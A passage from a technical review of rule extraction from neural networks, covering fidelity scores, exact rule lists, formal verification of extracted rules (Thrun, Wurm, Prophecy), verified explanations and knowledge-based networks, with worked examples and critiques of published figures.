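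The paper's figures for the particle detector are also inconsistent with these bounds. If the rules have 94.6% fidelity and 91.4% accuracy, the network's accuracy can be at most 96.8%, but the paper reports 97.9%. It reports the same figure for the breast cancer network, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

Both methods read the network's internal activations, but neither guarantees anything beyond the training cases, because each substitution is a tree fitted to those cases and can be wrong about any other input. For image networks, *ERIC* (2020) describes a method that turns each filter of a convolutional network into a true-or-false statement and extracts rules linking filters in one layer to those in the next. Before comparing such a rule with what is known about the subject, a specialist must also work out what each filter responds to. Here, too, extraction can become intractable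 as layers are added.

### An exact rule list

Lal and Mithal's own method does give a guarantee. Many modern networks use units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Within a region of inputs where every unit stays on the same side of zero, the whole network is just one weighted sum, and NN2Rules divides the inputs into such regions and reads off the answer in each. Their small example judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size, using two hidden units:

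$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5)$$

$$n_2 = \max(0,\; 3\,\text{red} + 2\,\text{yellow} + 2\,\text{small} + 3\,\text{medium} + 3\,\text{big} - 5)$$

The network outputs "ripe" if $n_1 + n_2$ is at least 1. Both units equal 1 for medium or big red tomatoes, and 0 for small red tomatoes and all yellow ones. The exact rule is therefore "red, and medium or big", which holds for every possible tomato, including any missing from the test set.

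The guarantee covers only inputs with a fixed list of values, so numbers such as age have to be sorted into ranges before training. Exactness also makes the rule sets long. From networks with only nine hidden units, the method extracted 182 rules for the car data and 12,802 for a census task of predicting who earns over $50,000. The census training data contained 1,793 distinct combinations of facts with a "yes" answer, so the exact description was about seven times as long as a list that memorised them. Some of this length is unnecessary, because the method always considers inputs in the same order and splits some rules needlessly.

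One remedy is to keep only the rules that apply to at least one training case. For the census network, this left 553 rules with 99.2% fidelity. On a nursery admissions task, dropping 38 of 280 rules left fidelity at 98.5%, but the shortened list reproduced only 53% of the network's errors. The discarded rules covered cases unlike any in the training data, and this network made many of its mistakes on those cases.

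### Stricter scores

Most new work still relies on fidelity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026) extracts general rules from programs that classify the nodes of a graph, and calls test-set fidelity the central quantity in that extraction. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) measures the fidelity of rules extracted from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. The rules have the form "if this concept appears, give this verdict, despite those others", and their fidelity ranges from 0.71 to 0.98 on seven datasets. At the lower end, they mispredict more than a quarter of the verdicts.

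Some papers infer fidelity from accuracy instead of measuring it. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a network with 96.3% accuracy and extracted rules with 94%, and treats the rules' consistently high accuracy as showing high fidelity. On a two-answer task, these figures allow any fidelity from 90.3% to 97.7%, depending on how many mistakes the network and the rules share.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) guards against this. It tests whether simple rules can stand in for large networks that classify the rows of a table, and sets four requirements. The rule's probabilities must correlate with the network's at 0.85 or above, its accuracy must be close to the network's, and its answers must agree with the network's more often than expected by chance. Fourth, altering the network's internals, for instance by evening out the attention in all layers but one, must show that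 the network depends on what the rule names.

The correction for chance uses Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{f - e}{1 - e}$$

where $e$ is the agreement expected if the two classifiers gave their answers independently, at the same overall rates. It can change a verdict completely. In another of ECLAIRE's breast cancer tasks, 91.3% of the cases belong to one class, and the rules' fidelity was 89.4%. If the network and the rules each chose the common class 91.3% of the time, they would agree on 84.1% of cases by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.33, far short of the 0.8 that the tabular study requires. Kappa does nothing for rare conditions, however. The benefit rules without distance would still score above 0.99.

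Another improvement is to report fidelity for each rule. *ReasonX* (2026) labels every leaf of a tree with the estimated probability that the network gives the same answer there. A leaf that covers 1% of cases with 50% fidelity lowers average fidelity by only half a percentage point, but anyone whose case falls in that leaf should know that its rule matches the network just half the time.

When networks predict amounts, the link between fidelity and accuracy is looser. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear formula that closely matched a network trained to predict medical insurance costs, with a fidelity score of 0.92 out of 1, but underperformed on the actual costs. The small part of the network's behaviour that the formula missed evidently helped it predict costs.

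### Putting the rules in place of the network

If the rules are used to make decisions in place of the network, their fidelity to it no longer matters. The network was only a means of obtaining the rules, as in Zhou's sense of extraction *using* networks, and the rules need to be compared only with domain knowledge.

*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves short rule sets to imitate a network, and can generate its own cases when the original data are unavailable. The rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, particularly on cases unlike the training data. The paper suggests that the network smooths out irregularities in the data, which makes general principles easier to find. The added accuracy helps people who use the rules, but the better the rules do on those unfamiliar cases, the less they reveal about the network. *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracts rules partly to reduce the hardware needed.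 The rules run directly on a small chip, where they need 30 arithmetic units whatever the size of the original network, compared with up to 301 for the networks. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as modest.

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, are the most explicit about what deployment guarantees. They trained a network to classify breast tumours, fitted a decision tree to its answers and turned the tree into 14 rules. They then compiled the rules into a second network whose structure consists only of those rules. They point out that this second network follows the rules exactly, but the tree only approximates the original network.

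To shorten the list, they removed rules singly, in pairs and in threes, 469 combinations in all, and measured accuracy each time. They also ranked the rules with SHAP, treating each rule as an input. The results for tumours and for a second dataset on diabetes were:

| | Original network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 94% | 89% (14 rules) | 92% (4 rules) |
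| Diabetes | 77% | 72% (31 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

The improvement from selection is less certain than it appears. The tumour accuracies are consistent with a test set of 171 patients, so the rise from 89% to 92% represents only five or six people. The paper mentions only a training set and a test set. If the team also used the test set to choose among the rule sets, some of the gain may be due to chance.

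Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report it. Judging by the accuracies, the four tumour rules could agree with the original network on anywhere from 86% to 98% of patients, and the eight diabetes rules on 50% to 96%. We might therefore learn almost nothing about the network from the eight diabetes rules, though this doesn't matter to a clinic that runs only the rules.

Whether the rules are medically right is a separate question. If the paper's rule numbering is consistent, one of the eight selected rules predicts diabetes from a person's level of education alone. It may act as a fallback for patients whom the other rules don't cover, and education may well correlate with diabetes in the survey data. A doctor reading the rules could still ask why this one was included, but nothing in them would reveal a missing condition, such as distance in the rules that Možina and colleagues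 first obtained.

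## Formal proof that a rule holds of a network

**Formal verification** proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a region, so it can rule out exceptions that a fidelity score misses because no test case hits them. Lal and Mithal's exact rule lists have this guarantee, but only for inputs that take values from a fixed list, and they can contain thousands of rules. It is often more practical to take one candidate rule at a time and either prove it or find an exception.

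### Where the demand came from

Engineers of safety-related systems had the strongest reason to want proofs. Nusser (2009) worked on airbag control, among other problems, in the thesis *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains*. According to a passage of the thesis quoted in MIRI's overview *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, experts in such fields distrusted neural networks, even those that were very accurate on the available data, because nobody could prove that they would perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

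Nusser's own solution combines many small models instead of using a large one. Each small model is limited to two or three inputs, so an expert can see everything it does in a plot, including in regions with no training data, and compare that with what is known about the domain. One plot could show a distance limit that reverses with patient type, as in the welfare benefit, but not a condition on five contribution years, which has too many inputs.

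A network that keeps learning after deployment is harder to verify. *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (Darrah, Taylor and Skias, 2004) describes a NASA control system, flown on a modified F-15, in which one network adapted during flight to changes such as a failed actuator. Tests before take-off cannot certify such a network because it may change during the flight.

This network stores a set of reference points and treats each input according to the nearest one. The team grouped the training cases by nearest point and recorded the smallest and largest value of every input in each group. One of the resulting rules applies to speeds between Mach 0.739 and 0.774, altitudes between 20,271 and 21,234, and certain ranges of two flight angles. It gives a range for each output. A reviewer could compare these ranges with the project's written requirements. For instance,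 if someone had wrongly started the network with reference points at zero, a rule might include speeds and altitudes outside those at which the aircraft flies.

Such rules summarise the training cases and do not prove how the network behaves on other inputs. On a benchmark of 150 iris flowers, the rules and the network agreed only 82% of the time. In the flight data, the first two published rules do not cover altitudes between 20,264 and 20,271, though rules for other groups may cover them.

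Darrah and colleagues suggested passing the rules to a model checker, a program that examines every state a formal model can reach. According to MIRI's overview, Taylor similarly proposed running formal safety analyses on extracted rules in 2005. But a proof about the rules applies to the network only if the rules describe the network accurately. At 82% agreement, a model checker could find the rules safe even though the network behaves differently from them in 18% of cases. Darrah's team later developed a geometric algorithm whose rules agreed completely with a snapshot of the network, which solves the problem until further learning changes the network.

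### Thrun's validity intervals

A method for proving rules on the network itself already existed. In 1995 Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, presented *validity interval analysis*, which works by contradiction. To prove "if the inputs lie in this region, then yes", it goes through these steps:

1. Restrict the inputs to the region, and assume that the output is "no".
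2. Work forwards. From the possible activations in one layer, calculate the smallest and largest activation of each unit in the next.
3. Work backwards. Use the intervals in the later layer to narrow those in the earlier one.
4. Repeat both passes. If no activations can satisfy all the intervals, no input in the region gives "no", and the rule holds.

Each narrowing step uses linear programming, a technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Activation functions are usually not linear, but they increase with a unit's total input, so an interval for the unit's activation corresponds to an interval for its total input.

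A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is small enough to work through by hand. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The candidate rule is "if $x_1$ is at least 0.8 and $x_2$ is at least 0.6, then $y$ exceeds 0.1". When both conditions hold, $h_1$ is at least 0.4 and $h_2$ is at most 0.4, so the forward pass shows only that $y$ is at least 0. This bound is too low because no single input produces both extremes. $h_1$ is 0.4 only when $x_1$ is 0.8, and $h_2$ is 0.4 only when $x_1$ is 1.

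The backward pass recovers some of that lost information. Assume the rule fails, so $y$ is at most 0.1. Then $h_1$ can be at most 0.5 and $h_2$ must be at least 0.3. For $h_2$ to be at least 0.3, $x_1$ must exceed $x_2$ by at least 0.3, which makes $x_1$ at least 0.9. For $h_1$ to be at most 0.5, $x_1 + x_2$ must be at most 1.5, which makes $x_1$ at most 0.9. The only input left is $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.6$, where $y$ is 0.2. This contradicts the assumption that $y$ is at most 0.1, so the rule holds.

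Most current tools would instead split the region according to whether $h_2$ is on:

- If $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, both units are on and $y = 2x_2 - 1$, which is at least 0.2.
- Otherwise $h_2$ is 0 and both inputs are at least 0.8, so $y = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is at least 0.6.

The true minimum is therefore 0.2. Splitting always gives an exact answer in the end, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

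Validity interval analysis does not split the problem into smaller cases. Thrun pointed out that it treats each layer of weights separately, which makes it too conservative and can prevent it from confirming a correct rule. If it finds no contradiction, the rule may still be true.

### The robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network of 13 units that predicted the position of a five-jointed robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. Some combinations of angles would put the tip below the surface of the table on which the arm stood, so an operator needs to know which combinations are safe. The program picked a random combination that no rule yet covered, then gradually widened the range of each angle for as long as it could still prove the answer.

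One rule began with a single position, described by an upper and a lower limit on each of the five angles. Eight of these ten limits turned out to be unnecessary. What remained was "if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°, then safe", which covers 17.1% of all positions. Later rules covered far less:

| Rules extracted | Average share of positions covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them |
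|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

(The paper's text says 11 rules are needed to cover half the positions, which conflicts with this table.) The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and the rules are boxes, so no finite number of them can fill the space. The uncovered positions lie mostly near the boundary, where the tip is close to the table and an operator most needs an answer. Thrun doubted that every network has a compact and accurate rule set, and suggested that the best description of a complex network may be the network itself.

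### How hard it is to check a rule

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies the difficulty of the general problem. A rule has the form

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$$

where $\varphi$ is a condition on the input, $N(x)$ is the network's output and $\psi$ is a condition on that output. The rule holds if the implication is true for every input. Wurm covers if-then rules whose conditions are ranges of single inputs or outputs, oblique rules, M-of-N rules, and *monotonicity rules*, which state that the output never falls when certain inputs rise.

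For ReLU networks, checking any of these is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in that class. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases. Checking M-of-N rules is in the same class as checking plain if-then rules, so the more compact form does not put checking in a harder class.

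A false rule can be disproved briefly by describing an exception. Giving the exception's exact input values might take very many digits, so Wurm instead lists which units are on, which conditions of the rule are met, and on which side of each inequality the input and output lie. Once the on and off units are fixed, the network is only a weighted sum, and linear programming can quickly check whether a matching input exists. In the small network above, the rule "if $x_1$ is at least 0.8 and $x_2$ is at least 0.6, then $y$ exceeds 0.3" is false. Given that both units are on, the search is only for an input that meets the rule's conditions and satisfies $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $2x_2 - 1 \le 0.3$. One such input is $x_1 = 0.8$, $x_2 = 0.6$. A true rule may have no comparably short proof, since every pattern of on and off units might need to be excluded.

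To show that the problem is as hard as any in the class, Wurm turns a famous logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Writing $f$ for a function that cuts off values below 0 and above 1, which a few ReLU units can compute, the construction is:

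1. For each variable $x_i$, one unit computes $f(2x_i - 1)$, which is 1 when the variable is true. Another computes $f(1 - 2x_i)$, which is 1 when it is false. At least one of the two is always 0.
2. For each clause, a unit adds up the three matching values and applies $f$, so it reaches 1 only if at least one of them is positive.
3. With $q$ clauses, the output is $\text{ReLU}(c_1 + \dots + c_q - (q-1))$, which equals 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

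The rule to check is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". This rule holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve every such puzzle fast. For example, three variables allow eight different clauses, and any choice of true and false violates exactly one of them. If the puzzle contains all eight, at least one clause unit is always 0, the sum never exceeds 7, and the output is 0 everywhere. If we remove one clause, the choice that violated only that clause becomes a solution, and the output there is 1.

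This result is about the worst case. Networks trained on loan or flower data are not built to encode logic puzzles, and a solver may prove a rule about them in seconds, but no solver is guaranteed to do so for every network.

### Rule sets that contradict themselves or leave gaps

Two of Wurm's questions concern only the rules. A set is *consistent* if some network could obey all of its rules, and *exhaustive* if the rules leave at most one permitted output for every input. Suppose an extraction method returns "grant the benefit to any spouse over 65" and "refuse anyone with more than £3,000". A 70-year-old spouse with £4,000 falls under both, so no network can obey both rules and at least one must be wrong. Checking for such conflicts can quickly expose some errors in a short list, though in general both questions are at least as hard as the complement of 3SAT. Rule sets that settle conflicts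 by majority vote, such as ECLAIRE's, are designed to allow contradictory rules.

Passing both tests is no evidence that the rules describe the network. For example, the debt rule for the loan network is consistent and exhaustive but false of that network.

Wurm also proves that no finite set of if-then, oblique and M-of-N rules can determine the exact output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. These rules can limit the output to a range, but they cannot express that it rises by 2 for every unit of $x_1$. Wherever the output changes with the input, one can alter the network slightly without breaking any rule. The theorem applies to numerical outputs, and rules can still determine the class for every input, as the exact rule for ripe tomatoes does.

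### Whether nobody had tried before

Wurm writes that, as far as the author knows, "no attempt in verification was made until now". Taken literally, this is wrong, because attempts began about thirty years earlier. Thrun proved thousands of individual rules about a trained network and proposed checking candidate rules from a decision-tree learner against the network, which is the task Wurm describes. Gallant's early method also accepted only rules that held of the network. Palade, Neagu and Puscasu, in *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*, likewise passed intervals through ordinary networks to obtain rules.

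Other precedents are weaker. Darrah and colleagues measured agreement on samples and proposed formal checking but did not carry it out. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) uses extracted rules, in the form of finite automata, to help verify how a recurrent network responds to small changes in a string, rather than proving that the rules hold of the network.

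The statement is more plausible if it refers to complexity theory, since none of these works classifies how hard it is to check each type of rule or examines consistency and exhaustiveness. Even in complexity theory, though, there was work related to Wurm's. Researchers who verify networks already worked with statements of the form "if the input satisfies this, the output satisfies that", and knew that proving them is hard in general. An extracted rule is such a statement, so existing verification software can check it.

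### Proving rules about inner units

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool for extracting and proving rules about a network's inner units, based on a method from 2019. The tool runs a network on many examples, records the activations in one layer, and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. Each branch that leads to a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if unit 12 is off and unit 29 is on, the answer is 2". For the rule that covers the most training examples, the tool then uses a solver called Marabou to check whether the network can give any other answer when the rule's conditions hold.

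Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate formal proof of rules on a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The verification tool Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For the digit 2, it excluded the answers 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, after 20 minutes in all.

The proof for 5 establishes less than it appears to. The rule refers to a layer with ten units, apparently the output layer, where each unit holds the score for one digit. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine scores. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so any input that satisfies the rule must score higher for 5 than for those eight digits. The solver only had to prove that 5 also scores higher than 9, whose limit is 2,664. The rule for 2 uses an earlier layer of 32 units and is a more serious test.

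The proofs also cover a smaller region than the rules do. Prophecy takes the training images that match a rule and restricts the solver to the range of pixel values and activations found in them. If the proof fails, Prophecy narrows the activations to those of a single image, and then the pixels as well. The proof always succeeds at that last step, but it establishes only that the network gives the answer already observed for that one image. Readers therefore need to know at which step a rule was proved.

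A specialist also can't easily compare such a rule with domain knowledge, since nobody knows in advance what unit 12 stands for. Prophecy's rules are more useful as intermediate steps in a proof. To prove that every input satisfying $A$ leads to output $B$, one can look for a pattern $\sigma$ in a middle layer and prove "$A$ implies $\sigma$" and "$\sigma$ implies $B$" separately. Each proof involves only part of the network, and $A$ and $B$ can be statements that a specialist understands.

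Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, but they proved no rules about it. They looked for patterns that distinguish CLIP's correct answers about cars and trucks from its incorrect ones, using 263,168 activations per image from 497 images. Their two example rules had no exceptions in the training images. On new images, the rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time and the rule for wrong answers 36%. The published figures imply that CLIP had classified 100 of the test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, so picking images at random would have been right 67% and 33% of the time. Gopinath and colleagues see "potential" in these rules, but the rules did little or no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because a decision tree with a quarter of a million activations to choose from can easily fit a few hundred images.

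### Verified explanations and the size of network they can handle

A *verified explanation* is a proved rule about inputs close to one case. For instance, the rule may be that the network's answer stays the same as long as a particular set of pixels keep their values and the other pixels change by no more than a stated amount. To find such a set, a program adds pixels, one by one or in batches, to those allowed to change, and each time uses a solver to check whether the answer still stays the same.

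The solver combines the two techniques from the worked example. It calculates bounds, and if they are too loose, it splits on whether some unit is on or off and calculates bounds for each half. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speed this up by reusing earlier splits and searching harder for exceptions, and report results for networks of very different sizes. These are their averages for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels:

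| ReLU units in the network | Time per image | Pixels that must keep their values | Of these, pixels the solver could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 seconds | 71 | not reported |
| 100 | 48 seconds | 83 | not reported |
| 24,600 | 10 minutes | 255 | 94 |
| 230,000 | 74 minutes | 457 | 249 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the permitted change was 0.1 of the brightness range for the smallest network, 0.2 for the next and 0.25 for the two largest. The last row is an average over only three images. The two largest networks had been trained specifically to make robustness provable, so an ordinary network of that size would probably be harder to verify.

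The last column counts pixels for which the solver neither proved that the answer was safe nor found an exception within its 60-second limit. An older definition includes these pixels in the explanation without separating them from the rest. On the largest network, that approach took about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels, none with an exception to show that it mattered. De Palma and colleagues keep the unsettled pixels separate, which is more honest, but a rule with 457 conditions is still no easier to compare with domain knowledge than the image itself.

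Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, reduce the work by checking only for a dangerous mistake that the user names. For a network that reads traffic signs, mistaking "Stop" for "60 kph" is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "No passing", even if the network is closer to making the second mistake. The method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score for "60 kph", then finds how many of the top-ranked ones can change together by a given amount while the solver can still guarantee that "Stop" scores higher than "60 kph". It uses binary search, so 784 pixels require only about ten calls to the solver.

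Wang and colleagues' method took 12 seconds on average to find an explanation for MNIST and 47 seconds for traffic signs. VeriX, an earlier method that considers every alternative answer, took 700 and 1,536 seconds. But the two methods prove different things. VeriX finds pixels that keep the answer from changing as long as they stay fixed. Wang and colleagues find pixels that can change, while all the others stay fixed, without one named alternative overtaking the original answer. The network could still switch to a different alternative, such as "No passing".

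They count it as an advantage that their sets are smaller than VeriX's, with 31 pixels against 765 for traffic signs. But their sets contain the pixels that are allowed to change, so a smaller set also means that the guarantee covers changes to fewer pixels. The small sets may be partly due to the solver. Their theorem that the method finds the largest possible set assumes a solver that never misses a true property, but one of the solvers in their experiments uses approximate bounds.

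### Checking domain knowledge without extracting a rule

The choice of "60 kph" as the dangerous alternative comes from knowledge of traffic, and the network had no part in it. The same can be done with whole properties. A lender may be unable to write down a complete scoring rule but still be sure that a higher income should never lower an applicant's score, other things being equal. For two applicants $x$ and $x'$ who differ only in income, the property is

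$$x_{\text{income}} \le x'_{\text{income}} \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \le N(x')$$

This compares two outputs, whereas an ordinary rule concerns one. Wurm therefore puts two copies of the network side by side and treats them as a single larger network. One copy receives $x$ and the other $x'$. The input condition requires the income in $x'$ to be at least as high as in $x$ and everything else to be equal, and the output condition compares the two scores. Any solver that can check oblique rules can then check this one, though it has to handle twice as many units.

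Suppose that the small network from the worked example is a credit model, where $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ is the applicant's payment record and $y$ is the score. With two hidden units there are only four cases:

| Units that are on | Score | Effect of higher income | Effect of a better payment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2x_2 - 1$ | none | rises |
| Only $h_1$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | rises | rises |
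| Only $h_2$ | $x_2 - x_1$ | **falls** | rises |
| Neither | 0 | none | none |

A better payment record provably never lowers the score, but a higher income sometimes does. For an applicant with a payment record of 0.2, raising income from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the score from −0.1 to −0.3. The rule proved earlier, that applicants with an income of at least 0.8 and a record of at least 0.6 score above 0.1, is still true. It did not reveal this fault because it does not cover the applicants affected.

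Monotonicity is a weak requirement, however, because, as Wurm notes, every constant function satisfies every monotonicity rule. A network that ignored age, as two of Bench-Capon's did, could still satisfy the rule that growing older never makes a claimant lose the benefit.

A stronger property is that nobody under 60 receives the benefit, whatever the values of the other 63 inputs. Stating it requires knowing the lower pensionable age but none of the other five conditions. The 1993 networks would fail, since Bench-Capon's plots already contain exceptions, and a solver could find these without a targeted test set. Those networks had between 12 and 37 hidden units, which makes them about as small as the smallest that De Palma and colleagues tested, although the two studies used different kinds of unit.

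The solver considers every combination of inputs in the region, including ones that never occur, such as a four-year-old who is married and has paid contributions for five years. When it finds an exception, someone who knows the domain has to decide whether the exception matters or whether to exclude such cases from the input condition. Excluding too many cases would let the proof succeed despite a real fault in the network.

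### What the proof is about

Thrun's rule for the robot arm was proved for the network's prediction of the tip's height. If the network overestimates that height by two centimetres, the arm can strike the table in a position that is safe according to the prediction, even though the rule describes the prediction correctly. Proving something about the arm itself would require comparing the network with the arm's known geometry. That geometry involves sines and cosines, so it does not fit the linear conditions that Wurm's rules allow.

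Similarly, a solver would easily confirm the home-owner rule for the loan network, because the rule is true of the network. The proof would make a bad lending policy look more respectable than a fidelity score could.

Even checking properties taken from the domain catches only the faults that somebody thought of. MIRI's overview quotes a 1993 warning by Fox that formal techniques are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate conditions and hazards. The loan network, for example, never refuses an applicant because of a higher income or for being free of debt, so a lender who checked these two reasonable properties would obtain two valid proofs. The lender would find the fault only by also checking whether an applicant with unpaid debts can be approved, or whether owning a home can change the decision.

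## Comparisons with written theories and expert judgement

A solver can check a property of a network only after someone has stated it. The statement usually comes from a textbook or a specialist, and either can be wrong. Some early researchers encoded textbook rules in the network before training, so that they could compare them with the rules they extracted afterwards.

### Networks built from a theory

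The KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural network) procedure turns a domain theory into a network. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with four rules: "if B and C, then A", "if not H, then B", "if G and not F, then B" and "if I and J, then C". Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a heavily weighted link into that unit. The first rule could use two links of weight 4 and a threshold of 6 (a bias of −6), since the total exceeds 6 only when both conditions are true. The procedure also adds links with weights near zero, so that training can bring in conditions the theory left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the theory. Training on labelled examples then adjusts the weights.

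To get rules back out, Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, treat each unit as either on or off and look for M-of-N rules, which fire when enough of the listed conditions are true:

1. Group the links into a unit that have similar weights, and give every link in a group the group's average weight.
2. Remove the groups that make no difference to whether the unit turns on.
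3. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain only the thresholds.
4. Write each unit as a rule, and simplify it where possible.

In their 1991 example of the second step, a unit has three links of weight 6.1, four of weight 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. Two heavy links total 12.2, which exceeds the threshold. One heavy link and all four light ones total only 10.5. The light links therefore never matter, and the rule is "at least two of the three heavy conditions".

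That removal is exact, but the second step also uses a heuristic that removes any group not needed for any training example. A condition that decides none of the training cases can therefore disappear from the rules even though the network still uses it. The age and distance conditions of the fictional benefit decided hardly any of Bench-Capon's training cases, so the heuristic could remove conditions like these.

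Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, publish a rule with two groups of conditions. The unit turns on if

$$6.1 \times n(B, E, C) + 3.2 \times n(A, G, F, D) > 10$$

where $n$ is the number of true conditions in the brackets. The possible totals are:

| True among B, E, C | True among A, G, F, D | Total | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
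| 2 or 3 | any number | at least 12.2 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 or more | at least 12.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | at most 9.3 | No |
| 0 | 4 | 12.8 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 or fewer | at most 9.6 | No |

The formula is therefore equivalent to three rules: at least two of B, E and C; one of B, E and C and at least two of A, G, F and D; or all of A, G, F and D. Together they cover 98 of the 128 combinations.

The unit itself behaves slightly differently. Before averaging, the four smaller weights were 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. The three largest of these add up to 10.1, which passes the threshold without B, E or C. The rule misses this one combination, so its fidelity to the unit is 127 out of 128, or 99.2%, and it is not strictly true of the network.

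### What training changed in two theories about DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. A *promoter* is a short stretch of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start copying a gene. A *splice junction* is a boundary between DNA that the cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it cuts out. Each problem came with a set of classified sequences and a theory taken from the biological literature.

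| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences used | 106 | 1,000 |
| Initial theory correct | 50% | 61% |
| Extracted rules agree with the network (training cases) | 99% | 93% |
| Agreement where the network is right | 98% | 95% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong | 10% | 31% |

Both theories were far too strict. The promoter theory rejected all 106 sequences and was right about half of them only because half were not promoters. The splice-junction theory recognised 40% of one type of boundary and 3% of the other. About half the sequences contain no boundary, so its overall accuracy of 61% means it classified nearly all of those correctly.

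Training improved both theories considerably. On new promoter sequences, the extracted rules and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the rules did significantly better than three programs that learned rules without a network. On splice junctions, the rules scored slightly better than the networks, though again the difference was not statistically significant, and a decision-tree program that used neither a network nor the theory did just as well. In Towell, Craven and Shavlik's chart for the splice-junction data, the networks and the rules both have error rates below 10%.

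The last row of the table shows that the rules, like the Trepan trees, reproduce too few of the network's mistakes. The promoter column can't be right as printed, because 98% and 10% cannot average 99%, even allowing for rounding.

The promoter theory required *contact* at two sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, and a *conformation* pattern meant to capture the twist of the DNA. The rules extracted after training kept both contact sites but dropped conformation.

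The contact rules also became more tolerant. Each position in DNA holds one of four bases, A, C, G or T. One of the original rules required T at position −12, A at −11 and T at −7. An extracted rule for the same positions requires at least two of "C at −12", "A at −11" and "T at −7", and excludes A or G at −12, anything but A at −11, and C or G at −7. Together, these conditions make A at −11 compulsory and allow only three of the 64 possible triples: C-A-T, C-A-A and the original T-A-T. A biologist could compare those three patterns with known promoters much more easily than the rule as printed.

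Towell and Shavlik take the loss of the conformation rules as evidence that bases outside the two contact sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. They point out that another program also dropped these rules and a third seldom used them, so their extraction method probably did not cause the result. The data may have, however, because every program learned from the same 106 sequences. The 53 negative examples were random stretches of viral DNA, which would seldom contain both contact sites by chance. Conformation would then almost never be needed to tell promoters from negative examples, and a learner could drop it whether or not real promoters need it, just as Bench-Capon's networks ignored age.

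A fair test of the hypothesis would require sequences with both contact sites but the wrong conformation. Real promoters that lack the conformation patterns would also count against it. The original theory rejected all 53 promoters, so some part of it was too strict, but that doesn't show which part.

### When the theory shapes the rules

Towell and Shavlik's method gives each extracted rule the name its unit had in the original theory. This makes the rules readable, but it assumes that training doesn't change what the units mean. In 1991 they wrote that examination of trained networks supported this assumption. By 1993 they were more cautious, writing that meanings were "usually" quite stable, but that when a theory lacked a term the network needed, training could change an existing unit to represent it. They thought the system should at least flag such rules for review.

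Suppose the lender from the earlier example builds a network with a unit called "free of debt", and training on the old records makes that unit respond to home ownership. The top rule would still read "approve if income covers the repayments and the applicant is free of debt". That is sound lending policy, but it would misdescribe the network, which responds to home ownership instead of debt. The lender would find the error one level down, where the rule for "free of debt" would list home ownership as its condition. In a theory with many levels, a reviewer may well stop before reaching the rule that shows the error.

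A theory can also persist after training on data that contradict it. Towell and Shavlik studied this with the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks with 432 possible cases and known correct rules. They corrupted the correct theory, for instance by deleting or swapping conditions, then built networks from the corrupted versions and trained them. For the first problem, the method recovered the correct rules from four of five kinds of corruption and added some useless conditions in the fifth.

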